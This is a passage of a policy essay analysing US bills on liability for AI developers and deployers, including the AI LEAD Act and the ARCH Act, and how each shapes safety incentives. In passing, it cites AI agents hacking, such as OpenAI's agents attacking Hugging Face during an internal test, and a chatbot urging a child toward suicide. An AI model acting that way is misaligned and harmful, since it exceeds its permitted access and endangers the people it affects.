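The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would not go that far. It would amend the hacking statute to make a developer criminally and civilly liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an agent's operator would also be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss.

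Before the bill came out, Hawley spoke of punishing "reckless" design, but the bill's test for developers is closer to negligence. Like other negligence rules, it would lead a developer to take reasonable care but give it no added reason to fund alignment research or drop a project that remained too risky. The words "should have known" do help, because a developer that avoided testing its agent's hacking skills could not plead ignorance.

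Criminal penalties could also influence a company that is nearly bankrupt. Damages don't deter a company with nothing left, but its managers can still go to prison, and Murphy said executives might. The threat of prison could, however, make managers too cautious about useful releases or too reluctant to disclose a break-in. Bailey raised the more technical concern that hacking laws are supposed to apply the same way to every technology.

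On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by the developers' agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

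The CLAIM Act would make even a careful developer pay for an attack that a court could trace to its agent. Unlike Hawley and Murphy's bill, it would therefore reward alignment research and discourage projects that remained too risky. Under either bill, the developer would pay nothing if the victim never found out whose agent had attacked it.

Trahan's separate FRONTIER Act might help with that problem because it includes a system for reporting AI incidents. But the reports would be confidential, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the bill. Unpublished reports of medical device problems did nothing to help patients sue, and confidential AI reports probably wouldn't help victims either unless the government warned them.

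The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, and would put government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The evaluators could find dangers that a developer had a reason not to look for. Developers could no longer excuse harm by saying that nobody at the company meant the agent to do what it did, but the victim would still have to show whose model had acted.

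### Treating AI as a product

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), by Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would write product liability for AI into federal law. A victim could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the last claim is truly strict, since the developer would be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". A victim claiming careless design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, but not if the design was "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not expressly define that phrase, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, an analysis by the law firm Leake & Andersson.

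The bill also relaxes the causation requirement slightly. In a design case, a court may infer that a defect caused the harm, without proof of a specific defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not due solely to other causes. That could help the family of a child whom a chatbot urged to commit suicide. It would not help a fraud victim, because scam emails ordinarily result from the actions of criminals rather than from a product defect.

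Some of the bill's provisions would limit its use in cases involving rogue agents. A defect must have existed when the developer sold or distributed the product, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue, so a hacked company would apparently have to rely on an attorney general to sue.

Under the most original part, a deployer (a business or person that uses or operates the AI) can be liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The court must dismiss the deployer if the developer is in the case and can pay, unless the deployer misused or substantially modified the product. A hospital choosing between two chatbots would have a reason to check whether each developer could pay a large claim, and a startup might buy insurance to win the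 hospital's business. If a foreign developer published a model and had no assets in the United States for victims to seize, the hospital that installed the model would carry the risk. Like Superfund's joint liability, the rule might also keep customers away from safe young companies that had little money.

Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. Supporters at the Senate Judiciary Committee stress that the bill "does not prescribe certain steps" for companies, which leaves developers to find the best precautions. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* argues that consumers currently have no clear way to hold developers to account. The way is clearer than it was, because the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI allowed a product liability claim to proceed, as UIC Law Library's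 *AI as a Product* notes. That ruling does not bind other courts, so a statute would still settle whether consumers can bring such claims.

*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* raises the narrower concern that the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. As with Superfund's liability for old waste, applying the bill to earlier harm could compensate past victims but could not make past releases safer.

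### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for state legislatures. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models "an abnormally dangerous activity", a category that includes blasting. A developer is liable "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", even if the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, but only for catastrophic harm "caused by" a frontier model. In its summary, the institute says that "victims can't prove what they can't see", but the bill relieves victims of proving negligence or defects, not causation.

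The bill relaxes one part of the causal link. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, for example one by training it and another by adapting it, each is liable for the whole loss and must then recover from the others according to their causal contributions. A developer avoids liability only if its part was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could call it a proximate cause. This helps victims who cannot tell which company's work made a model dangerous, but only if they can identify the model that harmed them.

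The bill directs claims to developers much as nuclear law directs them to reactor operators. It exempts businesses that use or adapt a model, provided they are independent of the model's developers, although other laws still apply to them. It also exempts cloud companies that have no say in the model's design or release. Its definition of a developer excludes passive investors, whereas Brazilian courts can hold financiers of a polluting activity liable. The bill voids contracts that make a customer cover the developer's liability, so a developer would have to vet its customers or raise its prices, and might stop serving some of them.

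A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes involving that model or its derivatives. Ramakrishnan worried that strict liability would encourage developers to publish weights, because published weights leave victims with less evidence. The five-year rule reduces that incentive only if investigators can still recognise the model. It also gives developers no reason to consider harm after five years, when copies will still be in circulation.

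The thresholds would distort some safety choices. Suppose a developer that has taken reasonable care faces a 5 percent yearly chance of an attack that would destroy $1,100 million of property. A measure that limited the damage to $950 million would prevent $7.5 million of expected harm a year. Under the ARCH Act, it would cut the developer's expected liability by $55 million a year, because damage below $1 billion would usually leave only a negligence claim. A careful developer would have no more reason than before to reduce the remaining risk of accidents that could never reach a threshold.

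The bill also counts deaths from all of a developer's models over 12 months, so 100 deaths linked to chatbots in a year could qualify. Since it is hard to show that someone would have survived if not for the chatbot, whether the families of the other 99 may use the Act could depend on one disputed death.

Its biggest weakness is that it creates debts of $1 billion or more without requiring developers to be able to pay them. The institute describes the harm as too large for victims or downstream businesses to absorb or insure against.

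A second model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026) relies on product liability instead. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party had substantially altered the model. Its central rule has no catastrophe threshold, so it could cover more accidents, but product claims generally require proof of a defect.

### Bills that would protect developers

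Opponents of new liability often point to competition with China. At the Senate hearing, Republicans Rick Scott and Joni Ernst said the United States must not fall behind. Strict liability makes releases more expensive, and some developers would delay or cancel projects. Supporters reply that it would shift risk from society to the companies seeking the revenue, as The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) puts it. The argument about China is strongest if foreign rivals can sell in the United States without facing the same claims. The AI LEAD Act tries to prevent that by requiring foreign developers to name an agent who can receive lawsuits.

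A national standard can also protect developers if it replaces stricter state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators are drafting a duty of care that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The bill would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text. If the override covered state liability laws like the one in Rhode Island's bill, developers would have a clearer duty but might not be liable for harm that occurred even though they met it.

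Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm and would displace some state AI laws, but would let states adopt stronger protections.

Other bills offer immunity in return for information. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers that publish their model's specifications and known limits. They would be immune when professionals such as doctors and lawyers made mistakes using the model, unless the developer had been reckless or worse. The professionals would remain liable. This makes sense for errors that a competent doctor would notice, such as a drug dose ten times too high. It works badly for flaws that only the developer could find, because the developer could fix them but would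 not have to pay for the harm.

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI supported, would go further. A developer that had published safety reports would not be liable for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or did at least $1 billion of property damage, unless the developer had caused it intentionally or recklessly. Those thresholds are similar to the ARCH Act's, but the effect is the opposite. A developer that had published its reports and was careless but not reckless could owe $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of property damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion.
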